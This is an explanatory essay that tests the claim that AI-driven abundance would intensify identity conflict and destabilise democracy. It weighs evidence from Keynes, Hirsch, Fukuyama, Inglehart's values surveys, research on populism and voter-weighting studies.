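# Could AI-Driven Abundance Intensify Identity Conflict and Destabilize Democracy?

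## The claim and its four steps

Advanced artificial intelligence may one day do most of the work that people now do for pay. Debate about that prospect mostly concerns who would own the machines and how everyone else would get an income. Some writers instead assume abundance, in which machines produce enough, and governments share it widely enough, for nearly everyone to have food, housing, care and most goods without needing to work for them. For about a century, politics in the rich democracies has been largely about wages, taxes and pensions. These writers expect that under abundance it would be about religion, nation, moral outlook and the standing of groups. They expect that each side would then come to see defeat as a threat to its existence, and that the rules of democracy would break down.

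Mass abundance does not exist anywhere, so nobody can test the claim directly. The claim's steps are easier to study, because countries have grown rich and groups have fought over language and religion before.

### Who makes the claim

People have argued for this claim mostly in short comments on internet forums about AI. One comment responds to *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of working notes on the forum LessWrong about how AI might put great power into few hands. A reader had suggested that people in a rich society have too much to lose from a coup to attempt one. Another reader replied that abundance removes restraints as well as grievances. After AGI (artificial general intelligence, or machines that match people across most mental work), the commenter argued, a faction need not fear a popular revolt or workers who sabotage its supply lines, and it can organise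 the removal of its rivals with little trouble. Wealth would no longer limit what factions pursue. The commenter expected disputes over identity to become much more common and thought them "easily heightened to existential stakes". A faction that merely believes it faces destruction would then have a reason to take power first. The commenter gave no examples because they would be too political for the forum.

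Others in the same circles add that people put up with neighbours whose values they dislike partly because nobody can thrive alone. A group with its own AI labour could found its own society and would have less reason to be tolerant.

David Althaus, who co-wrote an essay on ideological fanaticism, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Much of today's politics is about means. Two parties may both want jobs and affordable homes but disagree about how to get them. If nobody needs a job and goods are plentiful, those disagreements go away. Althaus suggests that the remaining disagreements may be about ultimate values, on which a fanatic will accept no trade or compromise. Althaus also agrees that contests over status could become more common as scarcity declines. Althaus made these remarks tentatively, in a reply to a reader, and does not offer them as a forecast.

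A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, envisions factions working with their own AGIs to spread their views. The commenter reasons that ethics and politics have no single correct answer on which intelligent systems would converge, so better machines would amplify differences. The commenter proposes something like a United Nations for AGIs.

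A bleaker version of the claim is that people want scarcity and conflict, and will find new things to be short of. Many people now consider internet connections and washing machines necessities, though both were once impossible luxuries. This version is hard to reconcile with the others, because if people's idea of the minimum rises as fast as output, they will keep fighting about money and need not fight about identity instead.

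Put together and stated as strongly as the arguments allow, the claim has four steps:

1. AI makes most people materially secure. Material security is a person's confidence that they will go on having what they basically need. It depends on distribution and insurance as well as on national income, so a driver without sick pay in a rich country may have less of it than a pensioner in a poorer one.
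2. Secure voters give identity and values more weight. The weight of an issue is how much it counts in a voter's choice, which is a separate matter from the side the voter takes. Someone can hold the same opinion of immigration for thirty years and start to vote on it only in the last five.
3. Parties respond by hardening the demands they make on behalf of their groups, until supporters on each side think that losing an election would end their way of life.
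4. Those supporters then accept breaches of democratic rules by their own leaders, because a rigged election looks better to them than the defeat they fear.

In this argument, each step depends on the one before it. If each had a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of all four occurring would be about 24 percent (0.7⁴). A reader can therefore think each step likely and the conclusion unlikely. The later steps can also occur without the earlier ones, since politicians in poor countries have stirred up identity conflict too. Evidence that identity conflict harms democracy therefore supports only half of the claim. The part about abundance depends on the first two steps.

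### What would count as damage to democracy

Identity conflict is political struggle over standing, membership or way of life between groups that differ in ethnicity, religion, nation, moral outlook or party. A country can have a lot of identity conflict and remain a democracy. A democracy here is a country where nearly all adults can vote, governments face regular elections they can lose, and the opposition can speak, publish and organise freely enough to have a real chance of winning. Chantal Mouffe and other theorists of "agonistic" democracy regard conflict as central to political life and think institutions exist to contain it.

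Democratic backsliding begins when an elected government weakens the elections, courts, press or other limits on its own power, as Viktor Orbán's government did in Hungary after 2010. Unlike a military coup, it usually proceeds by steps that look lawful. The notes in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* describe three kinds of check on power: formal checks, which include law and elections; the spread of money and armed force among many hands; and people's access to information, together with the tendency of truth to convince better than lies. The notes add that losing any one check makes the others easier to erode. In the four steps, the formal checks weaken because voters stop defending them. AI could also weaken the other checks directly, without any identity conflict, but that would be a different danger with different remedies.

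### Keynes, Hirsch and Fukuyama

The worry about life after scarcity goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), he forecast that living standards in the advancing countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years if there were no major wars or major population growth. Humanity would then have solved, or be close to solving, "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. Keynes expected the difficulty to be psychological. People whose ancestors had always had to strive for a living might suffer something like a general nervous breakdown when they could stop. As an example, he pointed to the wives of well-off men, who had lost their old household tasks and found nothing to replace them.

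The more useful part of the essay for politics is Keynes's distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, and relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above others. Keynes granted that relative needs might have no limit, but then largely set the distinction aside. Incomes in rich countries have since grown roughly as he forecast, but working hours have not fallen nearly as far as the fifteen-hour week he had in mind, which suggests that he gave relative needs too little weight.

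The economist Fred Hirsch (1976) built a theory on that exception in *Social Limits to Growth*. He used the term positional goods for things, such as rank, whose value lies in having more of them than others do. Growth cannot give everyone more of these. If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees better. Only a tenth of jobs can be in the top tenth, however rich the country is. Even if machines built houses for everyone, only one would have the best view of the bay. Hirsch argued that as ordinary goods get cheaper, people put more of their effort into competing for position, and growth disappoints them because most of them cannot win.

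Hirsch's argument supports part of the second step in the claim about abundance. But the rivalry he described is between individuals competing in school admissions and the housing market. It becomes identity conflict only where people compete for rank as members of groups, over whose holidays the nation keeps or whose history its schools teach. Hirsch's argument does not imply that they will.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama offers a reason why they might. His book *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) borrowed Plato's word *thymos* for the part of the soul that wants respect, alongside the parts that reason and desire. He returned to the idea in a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Most people want others to treat them as equals, which Fukuyama calls isothymia. Some want others to see them as superior, which he calls megalothymia, and liberal democracy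 has trouble satisfying them because it promises everyone the same standing. His example of isothymia is the campaign for gay marriage. Civil unions could have settled inheritance and survivors' rights, but campaigners still wanted marriage. Fukuyama thinks they wanted the state to treat their love as having equal dignity. He makes a similar point about communist countries, which provided jobs, a guaranteed income and health care, but whose citizens most resented having no say. This is weaker evidence than the marriage campaign, because those citizens could also see that their western neighbours lived better.

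Fukuyama's 1992 book ends with the boredom of a secure life. He warned that people with no injustice left to fight may fight against their own peace and prosperity, for the sake of the struggle. He cited the students who rebelled in Paris in 1968, who were the comfortable children of one of the freest and richest societies on earth. In the conversation with Mounk, he described something similar in the United States now. He said that Americans face no great crisis and that one could argue things have never been better materially, but that many Americans still want to reject the ideas that produced their comfort. He also conceded that writers on the crisis of liberalism offer about seven competing explanations of it.

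Fukuyama endorses the claim about AI only in part. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Joseph Walker asked him to imagine machines that replace human labour and a basic income that covers everyone's needs. Walker pointed out that business has given ambitious people an outlet that keeps them away from politics and war. Keynes made much the same point in 1936, when he wrote that it was better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens. Walker asked where such people would go once business no longer needed them. Fukuyama answered that they were already in politics, and named Donald Trump and Elon Musk.

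He rejected the rest of the scenario. He said that people draw their dignity from work and so will never accept a basic income as a substitute for it. He also said that human desire keeps growing, because otherwise billionaires would stop working. The billionaire example shows that people will always want more, but not that anyone will pay a human being to supply it. Walker objected that people may keep busy with projects while machines do all income-earning work more cheaply. The point about dignity is harder to answer, and it changes the first step of the claim. If most people get their standing from work, a government could guarantee everyone's income and still leave millions of them feeling useless. Any anger that followed would come from losing that standing much more than from boredom.

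### Why money settles some disputes and not others

All three writers depend on the idea that there are quarrels growth cannot buy off. A small example shows what is special about them.

A company has $100 a day per worker to divide between wages and profit. The workers and the owners each want $60, which together is $20 more than there is. If they split the sum evenly, each side falls $10 short of its demand. A strike that costs each side $15 would be worse for both, so they have good reason to settle. If better machines raise the sum to $120, both sides can have what they asked for.

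Now take a country with two communities of equal size, in which everyone lives on $100 a day and each community wants its own language to be the only official one. Raising all incomes tenfold would not let both communities get what they want. It also would not let the winners pay the losers enough to accept the result, under two assumptions. The first, which economists often make, is that doubling a person's income does that person the same amount of good at any level of income. The second is that seeing one's language demoted feels as bad as having one's income halved twice. Someone on $100 a day would then need $400 to be as well off as before, but each pair of citizens, one from either side, has only $200 between them. At $1,000 a day, the loser would need $4,000 and the pair would have only $2,000.

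The result depends on how much the loss hurts. If demotion felt like losing a tenth of one's income, about $11 a day would make up for it, and the winners might well pay that. An issue is indivisible, then, when the parties believe that it can't be shared and that money can't make up for losing it, and those beliefs can change. Languages can share official status, for example, as they do in Switzerland and Canada. Party leaders can also make an issue seem indivisible by telling followers that sharing would be surrender, which is how the third step is supposed to work.

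An offer of money can also make matters worse. In an experiment that Mounk and Fukuyama discuss, one player proposes how to divide $100 and the other can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. Many people turn down $10 when the proposer keeps $90, because they would rather lose the money than accept the insult. Part of the dispute is about respect, even though money is at stake. Abundance would make the $10 matter less to the person offered it, and so make it easier to refuse.

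### Two rival predictions

Many people expect abundance to calm politics, and their reasoning is strong for disputes about income but weaker for disputes about social standing. When an election decides who gets a government job, a pension or a plot of land, the losers may go hungry, so they have reason to resist the result. If everyone is comfortable whoever governs, the losers can accept defeat and wait for the next election. But a comfortable person may still find it unbearable to live under another group's religious law.

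Other critics accept that identity conflict is rising in rich countries but deny that abundance has caused it. Althaus notes that the United States is very wealthy but also highly unequal, with weaker safety nets than most other liberal democracies, and suggests that its bitter politics may owe more to insecurity than to "post-scarcity boredom". People who fear for their livelihood may turn to their own group for protection and blame outsiders for the threat. If so, the dangerous period is when AI destroys jobs faster than governments replace the lost incomes, and abundance that reached everyone would be a cure.

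*Hidden Tribes* (2018), a survey of Americans by the organisation More in Common, offers a counterpoint to Althaus. It sorted people by their political beliefs and found that the most committed groups at both ends were well off. The Progressive Activists had the highest education and social position of any group and felt the safest. The Devoted Conservatives were among those with the highest incomes and felt more secure than most Americans. These findings count against the view that insecurity alone explains political zeal. They do not establish that comfort made these people zealous, since people with money and education take more part in politics of every kind.

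The two explanations predict identity conflict in different places. If insecurity drives it, conflict should flare in a town where the main factory closes and fade in a country where a generous safety net has protected everyone for thirty years. If the four steps are right, the long-protected country is at greater risk. Ronald Inglehart's theory that people who grow up secure come to value self-expression over economic stability is relevant to the second case, although voters can value self-expression without hating anyone.

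Whichever prediction is right, the first step has barely begun, and for now AI is making some goods more expensive. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the major AI firms' investment commitments for 2025 at roughly $300 billion, spread across chip supply chains, power grids and specialised labour. This demand has pushed up prices for two years, and shoppers now pay more for consumer electronics as a result.

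## Values surveys and rising prosperity since 1945

Western Europe after 1945 offers the largest test so far of the second step, in which secure voters give identity and values more weight. Within one lifetime, most western Europeans went from war and rationing to steady growth and welfare states. From 1970, pollsters repeatedly asked them what mattered most to them, using questions designed by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. His theory was narrower, and on the whole more hopeful, than the claim writers on politics often credit him with proving, that rich societies give up class politics for culture wars.

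### Inglehart's theory and his questions

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008) sets out two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people most value whatever they need most urgently, so they put food and safety first until these seem assured, and then care more about belonging, esteem and self-expression. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly settle before adulthood and reflect the conditions of that time. For example, a woman who grew up hungry in the 1930s may still worry about prices in 1975, even though she has a pension and plenty of food, while her granddaughter, who has never missed a meal, may care more about free speech.

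Together, the hypotheses imply a delay between an economic boom and its effect on the electorate. The first children raised in a boom reach voting age fifteen or twenty years after it starts, and the electorate changes only as they replace older voters. Inglehart also insisted that people's values change because of their sense of security, not income itself.

To measure these priorities, interviewers show people four goals for their country: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in important government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. Each person picks the most important goal and the next most important. Researchers classify people who pick order and prices as materialists, those who pick more say and free speech as post-materialists, and everyone else as "mixed".

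A longer version lists twelve goals in three groups of four, and people pick two from each group. Researchers score each person from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of these post-materialist goals the person picks: more say at work and in the community, more say in government, free speech, a less impersonal society, and a society where ideas count for more than money.

Suppose a nurse picks economic growth and more say at work from the first group, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech from the second, and fighting crime and moving toward a society where ideas count more than money from the third. She scores 3 out of 5. The four-goal version uses only the second group, and it classes her as "mixed" because she picked one goal of each kind.

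Neither list mentions religion, ethnicity or immigration. A voter whose main worry is that newcomers are changing the country might well pick "maintaining order" and so count partly as a materialist. A rise in post-materialist values is therefore different from a rise in identity politics, although people often equate the two.

### What happened to each generation

The first surveys, in 1970, covered Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

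A single survey could not show why younger people were less materialist. They might have grown up under different conditions and would keep their values for life, or everyone might grow more materialist with age, in which case society as a whole would not change. To find out, Inglehart tracked birth cohorts, groups of people born in the same span of years, in surveys from 1970 to 2006. The cohorts did not become more materialist as they aged. All of them moved toward materialism when the economy was bad, especially when inflation was high, and moved back when it recovered. Some of that movement results from the survey's design, since one of the four goals it lists is fighting rising prices.

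As younger generations replaced older ones, the ratio of post-materialists to materialists rose. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 4 to 1 in the six countries. By 2006, post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, a 3-to-1 lead for materialists became a 2-to-1 lead for post-materialists. In poorer and more troubled countries, materialists were far more numerous, outnumbering post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia.

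But the shift had stalled among younger Europeans. People born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born in the decade before them, and perhaps slightly less. Inglehart argued that this was because security had stopped rising. Economies had grown, but inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment had left most people little or no better off. The stall fits the theory that values depend on security better than the theory that they depend on national wealth.

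Tormos (2012) disputes the socialisation hypothesis in *Valores postmaterialistas y aprendizaje político adulto*, finding that adults' values also shifted as prosperity grew. Inglehart's own figures allow for some change in adulthood, because most of his cohorts ended the period slightly more post-materialist than they began it. If values form only in youth, any major political effects of AI-driven abundance would come decades later, but some could come within a few years if adults adjust too.

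The comparison with AI is also limited, since post-war Europeans felt secure largely because they had steady jobs. Nobody has followed a generation that grew up secure without expecting to work. If Fukuyama is right that people get their dignity from work, such a generation might answer the surveys quite differently.

Inglehart also founded the World Values Survey, which has extended this kind of research to much of the world since 1981. *New dataset versions*, from the European Values Study, reports that the two projects together interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022, the years of the World Values Survey's latest complete wave. *World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises an analysis of the 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey more than once between 1981 and 2022. Their values diverged over that period,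 most of all on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Uneven prosperity might therefore widen moral disagreement between countries while narrowing it within some of them.

The University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page gives January 2024 as the start of the next wave, which is due to run until 2026. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in its first country in December 2025. These will be the first waves conducted entirely since AI chatbots came into wide use.

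### More tolerance, but more politics about culture

As post-materialist values spread in the rich democracies, people also became more tolerant of outsiders, and a larger share of politics came to concern culture. The claim that abundance intensifies identity conflict depends on the shift toward cultural politics, but the rise in tolerance counts against it.

Tolerance rose substantially. The share of people in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands who said that homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44 percent in 1981 to 21 percent in 2006. The share who thought men had more right than women to scarce jobs fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 20 percent in 2006. As Inglehart expected, younger people were more tolerant. In 1981, 34 percent of those aged 18 to 24 thought homosexuality never justifiable, compared with 75 percent of those aged 65 or over.

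Post-materialists were also friendlier to foreigners. Inglehart and Norris's 2017 article *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* reports earlier surveys from the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden. In these surveys, 70 percent of materialists thought employers should favour people of their own nationality over immigrants when jobs are scarce, compared with 25 percent of post-materialists. Materialists were also six times as likely to say they would not want foreigners as neighbours. The question about jobs partly measures fear of competition, which abundance might remove, so the question about neighbours is better evidence of feelings toward foreigners as such.

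Inglehart's theory therefore predicts that people who grow up secure will care about self-expression but find other groups less threatening, whereas the claim about abundance predicts that they will find them more threatening. His evidence favours his prediction, but the survey questions concern foreigners, women and gay people. A person can welcome all of them as neighbours and still detest supporters of the other party.

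Politics nevertheless shifted toward cultural issues. Inglehart and Norris cite an analysis of party manifestos in thirteen western democracies from 1950 to 2010. In those manifestos, economic issues were almost always more prominent than non-economic ones until about 1983, and less prominent after that. Non-economic issues include more than identity, however, and the issues a party emphasized in its manifesto may not be the ones that decided its supporters' votes.

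Voting also became less tied to class. One index subtracts the percentage of middle-class voters who back the left from the percentage of working-class voters who do. If 75 percent of workers and 25 percent of the middle class vote for the left, the index is 50. Sweden's index was about 50 in 1948 and had fallen to 26 by 1990. In the United States, the index fell almost to zero. Views on abortion and same-sex marriage became better predictors of votes than income.

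So the second step holds in part. As these countries became more secure, cultural questions took up more of their politics, while public opinion on many of them became more tolerant. A voter who starts to vote on gay rights because she supports them makes politics more about culture without becoming a fanatic.

### Why authoritarian parties grew

Parties hostile to immigrants gained ground in some of the richest and safest countries in history, which is hard to explain if security makes people tolerant. Norris and Inglehart estimate in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that authoritarian populist parties' average share of the European vote had more than doubled since the 1960s and that their share of parliamentary seats had tripled.

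In the 2017 article, subtitled *The Silent Revolution in Reverse*, Inglehart and Norris answer by separating two questions: why some people vote for these parties and others do not, and why so many more people vote for them now than thirty years ago.

Inglehart and Norris attribute support for populist parties to culture, using data from 32 countries in the European Social Survey, a regular survey of attitudes. All five cultural factors they examined, including hostility to immigration and authoritarian values, helped to predict a vote for these parties, but only one of five economic factors, employment status, did. Support was strongest among small business owners, who are not the poorest people in these countries.

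On the second question, Inglehart and Norris blame insecurity. Real incomes had stagnated or fallen for many people, jobs had become less safe, and immigration had risen. These changes could push the whole population toward authoritarian parties even if the same kinds of people remained the most likely to vote for them. Similarly, smokers are more likely than others to get lung disease, but smog can raise the rate for everyone. They said they lacked the long-term voting data needed to show this, and called their conclusions tentative.

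Their historical examples are suggestive, but the figures need careful reading. The Nazis won less than 3 percent of the German vote in 1928 and 44 percent in 1933, after the Depression. But by the 1933 election Hitler was chancellor and his followers were terrorising opponents. The 37 percent they won in July 1932 is a fairer measure of the effect of economic collapse, and it is still a very large rise. The Danish People's Party rose from 7 percent in 2004 to 27 percent in 2014, before and after the financial crisis, but these were European Parliament elections, in which voters often punish governing parties. The party gained much less in national elections, rising from 13 percent in 2005 to 21 percent in 2015.

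Inglehart and Norris also describe how the turn to cultural issues, which prosperity had encouraged, led parties to pay less attention to redistribution. Unions weakened, inequality rose and many people became less secure, which made them more receptive to authoritarian leaders. They expected AI to make this worse. In what they call "Artificial Intelligence society", computers replace even highly educated professionals, and without government action almost all the gains go to a small elite. In their account, insecurity destabilizes democracy, and they recommend a return to redistribution. The claim that abundance itself destabilizes democracy would be right only if the same trouble came even when governments redistributed the gains.

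### Schäfer's re-analysis

*Cultural Backlash* adds a theory of when backlash happens. As education, city life and ethnic diversity spread, societies become more liberal. At some point, older conservatives realise that they are losing their majority. Norris and Inglehart call this the tipping point and argue that it leads many of them to vote for authoritarian parties. The theory is reassuring in the long run, because younger voters will eventually replace these older conservatives.

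Schäfer (2021), in *Cultural Backlash?*, reanalysed the same surveys and found much less conflict between generations. The difference came partly from how Norris and Inglehart had presented the numbers. For example, if older people rate a statement in favour of gay rights at 3.6 on average and younger people at 4.2, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), both groups lean toward agreement. But subtracting the overall average of 3.9 turns those scores into minus 0.3 and plus 0.3, so the groups seem to be on opposite sides. When Schäfer put the European answers back on their original scale, every generation on average agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish.

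The gaps in broader values were also small. On a scale of authoritarian values from 0 to 100, Norris and Inglehart's own estimates were 69.3 for people born before 1946 and 62.9 for those born between 1980 and 1996. On libertarian values, the generations differed by only 2.2 points. Schäfer notes that most people in every generation valued both freedom and order, so the generations did not form two camps.

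The voting results fit the theory less well. In newer data from 22,470 respondents, the generations hardly differed in how often they voted for parties that were both authoritarian and populist. Once Schäfer accounted for other characteristics, including education, occupation and political views, younger people were more likely than older ones to vote for such parties.

Norris and Inglehart have a partial defence. Growing up in a particular era might shape a vote partly through some of those other characteristics, such as attitudes to immigration, so accounting for them can hide the effect of generation. Schäfer also confirmed that young people choose less authoritarian parties on average. But even without that adjustment, older people did not favour authoritarian populists in the way the theory requires. *The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025) likewise finds that a generational divide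 in values matters only in specific cases. Baro and Todal Jenssen (2025) argue that cultural backlash alone cannot explain these parties' success in Europe.

Schäfer did not reject culture as an explanation. Opposition to immigration strongly predicted votes for these parties, while general authoritarian values no longer did once he accounted for other factors. Many of their voters may not object to women's equality or same-sex marriage. This matters for forecasts about abundance because a conflict between generations would end as the older one died, whereas one over immigration could continue among young people who have grown up comfortable.

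### A victim of its own success

*Inglehart says European social democracy is a victim of its own success*, a University of Michigan summary, describes another of Inglehart's arguments, which is much closer to the claim about abundance. He argued that strong welfare states gave Europeans economic security, so they worried less about money and more about changes in their neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces. Those worries, often about race, religion, gender and nationalism, then became key to their votes for right-wing candidates.

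This is compatible with the argument that insecurity feeds these same parties if the importance voters give an issue and the side they take on it change at different speeds. For example, a factory worker who grew up poor in the 1930s might have been wary of foreigners all his life but voted for the left while his wages depended on the union. By 1990, a safe pension would have let him vote on immigration instead, without having changed his views on it.

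This suggests that identity conflict might be most likely in the first decades of abundance, when voters have become secure but still hold attitudes they formed in harder times. The worker's grandchildren would be more tolerant. Inglehart did not make this forecast. If it were right, older voters should have backed authoritarian populists more often than younger ones, and Schäfer's results give reason to doubt that they did. Still, this version of the second step fits Inglehart's theory best, and it would apply to nearly everyone now alive if AI brought abundance within a decade or two.

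### Culture wars in poor countries

In his essay *Class Politics*, Seth Ackerman rejects the idea that societies move from material to cultural politics as they get richer. He was replying to commentators who had adopted an economic model in which moral values are a luxury good. He pointed out that the term "culture war" comes from the *Kulturkampf* of the 1870s, when Otto von Bismarck's government repressed the Catholic Church in Germany. German liberals saw the church as an obstacle to progress in education, science and the status of women. Catholics responded by rallying to their own party.

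The United States had a similar history. In 1880, income per person was about $7,600 in today's dollars, lower than in Guatemala or Vietnam today. Yet historians of the period largely agree that religion and culture influenced voters more than class did. Protestants from strict, moralising churches voted Republican whether they were workers, farmers or businessmen. Catholics, drinkers and most white southerners voted Democratic. Economic issues did not become the main influence until the 1930s.

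Ackerman's history shows that culture wars are not confined to rich societies. A defender of the second step can reply that prosperity may still make them more likely. Nineteenth-century governments also did little to redistribute income, so voters had fewer economic policies to choose between. And Inglehart's theory predicts hostility between religious groups in a poor country, because insecurity makes people distrust outsiders. Ackerman does establish that the class politics of the mid-twentieth century was not a natural starting point. If economic politics arose from particular events such as the Depression, the decline of class voting since the 1950s may owe as much to the passing of those events as to prosperity.

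Ackerman adds that Inglehart never thought class politics was finished. If post-materialists kept increasing, too few materialists would remain for much conflict between the two sides. If security declined instead, economic demands would return. In 2016 Inglehart wrote that he could already see signs of this, as the majority began to share an interest against a small elite.

The economics writer Maia Mindel goes further in *The culture war is a symptom* (January 2026), arguing that the "post-material" account of current politics is wrong. American voters were gloomy about the economy under Joe Biden because prices and interest rates were high. Republicans in Virginia built their 2025 campaign for governor around transgender issues but had a net rating of minus 13 points with voters on those issues. Donald Trump's approval suffered much more from his record on the economy and health care than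 from his association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Mindel also observes that income and education are now the main predictors of which party a person supports.

Mindel's evidence that prices can decide an election is good, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why people belong to one political camp or the other. Inflation can change the government by moving a few undecided voters, while most people stay with their side for cultural reasons. Education is also ambiguous evidence, because graduates differ from other people in their values as well as their pay. In 2016 exit polls, voters most concerned about the economy favoured Hillary Clinton, and those most concerned about immigration favoured Trump. Research linking automation to radical-right voting gives Mindel more support, since job losses may be what makes people receptive to cultural appeals.

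Voters who punish a government for the price of groceries are still worried about affording them. So even if Mindel is right about the present, current American elections cannot show what voters would do if abundance removed that worry.

### Growth and the belief that others gain at your expense

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that economic growth makes people more generous. He suggests that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with others. When their lives are clearly improving, the first comparison satisfies them and they care less about the second. They then find it easier to accept immigrants and to support equal rights. His American examples include the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which came during a long boom, and the racial segregation laws and hostility to immigrants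 that followed hard times in the late nineteenth century. He acknowledges the Depression as an exception, because it produced the New Deal.

In Friedman's theory, whether income is rising matters more than how high it is. A family whose income grows by 3 percent a year for twenty years, from $40,000 to about $72,000, has more reason to feel generous than a family whose income stays at $80,000. Friedman warned that wealth does not protect a country from intolerance once growth stops. A transition to abundance might therefore be a tolerant time if most people shared in the gains. Trouble could come later, when everyone had grown used to comfort and could improve their position only by overtaking someone else.

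In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) studied the belief that one side can gain only what another loses. They surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023 and asked how far they agreed with four statements. One was that if an ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of other groups. The others were similar statements about non-citizens, trading partners and income classes. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

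People with higher scores were more likely to want limits on immigration, but they also gave more support to redistribution and to affirmative action for women and Black Americans. The belief cuts across party lines. Republicans with high scores were more open to redistribution than other Republicans, and Democrats with high scores were more worried about immigration than other Democrats and more likely to have voted for Trump in 2016.

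Younger Americans scored higher on zero-sum thinking than older ones, and had grown up while the incomes of the poorer half of the population were growing more slowly. But the difference in scores could simply be an effect of age, so Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey to compare people of the same age who grew up under different conditions in different countries. Among 91,029 respondents, those whose countries' economies grew faster during their first twenty years thought in less zero-sum terms.

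The link is statistically clear but small. If a country grew 3 percentage points faster every year for twenty years, its income per person would end up about 80 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. That much extra growth is associated with a score only about 0.01 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the link is causal, such growth would hardly transform how people see other groups.

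Moving up relative to others seems to matter more. The American survey asked people to rate the income of their current household and the one they grew up in on a five-point scale, from far below to far above average. Each step up from their childhood position was associated with a zero-sum score about 0.02 lower. In the international data, a difference that size would correspond to roughly 6 extra percentage points of growth a year throughout childhood. The comparison is crude because the two surveys measured zero-sum thinking with different questions. But it raises Fred Hirsch's problem again, since growth cannot move every household up the ranking.

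All four statements in the American survey and the single question in the World Values Survey also concern money. They cover the kind of dispute that growth can best ease, but not indivisible issues such as the choice of an official language.

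## What extra income does to American voters

Inglehart compared generations, but those that grew up richer also grew up with more schooling and more immigration, which makes the effect of income hard to isolate. Studies of individuals test the second step more cleanly. At any given time, richer American voters seem to give values slightly more weight than poorer ones do. Studies in several countries have also followed people who received money by chance, and their politics hardly changed.

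### Values as a luxury good

Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer, as many do with holidays. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) apply this idea to voting. They assume that a voter who worries about the rent will more often vote for a party whose values she dislikes, if its economic policy helps her, than a voter without that worry. They do not assume that poor people have weaker values.

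In their model, a voter's overall satisfaction with government, U, is a weighted average of two parts:

U = [1 − w(y)]M + w(y)P

M is material satisfaction, which depends on the voter's income and on how well economic policy suits someone in that position. P is the voter's satisfaction with how closely policy matches their values. The weight on values, w, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the voter's absolute income, y.

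Suppose a poor woman with conservative moral views would get 1 more unit of M from the left party's economic policy than from the right's, and 1 more unit of P from the right party's social policy than from the left's. If w is 0.4, the economic advantage counts for 0.6 and the social advantage for 0.4, so she votes left. Everyone's income then grows in the same proportion until her w reaches 0.6. She is still poor compared with other people, so the left's economic policy suits her as well as before, and her values haven't changed. But the economic advantage now counts for 0.4 and the social advantage for 0.6, so she votes right.

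A rich man with liberal moral views may move the other way. If he gains 1 unit from the right's tax cuts and 1 unit from the left's social policy, he votes right when w is 0.4 and left when it is 0.6. If there are as many voters like him as like her, the election result stays the same, but each party now consists mostly of people who share a moral outlook, rather than people with similar incomes as before.

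In the model, disputes over values are also harder to settle with money. In the earlier example of two language communities, the compensation the losers needed rose in proportion to their income. If values are a luxury good, it rises faster than income. Losing 1 unit of P hurts as much as losing about half of one's income when w is 0.4, and almost four-fifths when w is 0.6.

Higher income could raise or lower w. An extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, which makes values more important by comparison. But a rich person also has more money at stake in economic policy. A tax increase of 5 percentage points costs someone earning $30,000 a year $1,500 and someone earning $300,000 a year $15,000. These two effects cancel out if doubling a person's income always does that person the same amount of good. Enke and his co-authors therefore assume that w rises and look to surveys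 for support.

Abundance could also make values more important in politics without changing w. In the model, a voter's preferred economic policy depends on how their income compares with the average. If everyone had the same income, they would have the same material interest in taxes and spending, and only values would divide them. This is close to Althaus's argument about means and ends. However, it depends on incomes being equal, and a very rich society could still be unequal.

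### How voters divide 100 points

For a 2023 draft of the paper, Enke and colleagues surveyed 1,198 Americans online, about 500 of them Democrats, 500 Republicans and 200 independents. Respondents first chose a position on five social issues (immigration, affirmative action, free speech, abortion and LGBTQ rights) and five economic ones (the minimum wage, taxes on rich households, taxes on businesses, health care, and taxes or subsidies for fossil fuels). To measure issue weight directly, the survey then asked them to divide 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each would count in their choice of a candidate.

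Respondents with household incomes below $10,000 gave each social issue about 8.4 points. Those with incomes of at least $150,000 gave each about 1.1 points more, a difference of 13 percent. The difference remained about the same after accounting for age, sex, education, religiosity and the respondent's opinion on the issue.

The difference is statistically clear but modest. Across the five social issues, it raises the total from about 42 points to about 47.5, so even the richest respondents gave economic issues more than half of their points. If we used those shares as w in the worked example, the poor conservative woman would still vote left at the top of the income scale. Each doubling of household income was associated with only about a quarter of a point more for each social issue. At that rate, incomes would have to rise about fourteenfold before the average respondent gave economic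 and social issues equal weight. Abundance might bring such a rise, but no survey of people living today can show whether the same rate would hold over so large an increase.

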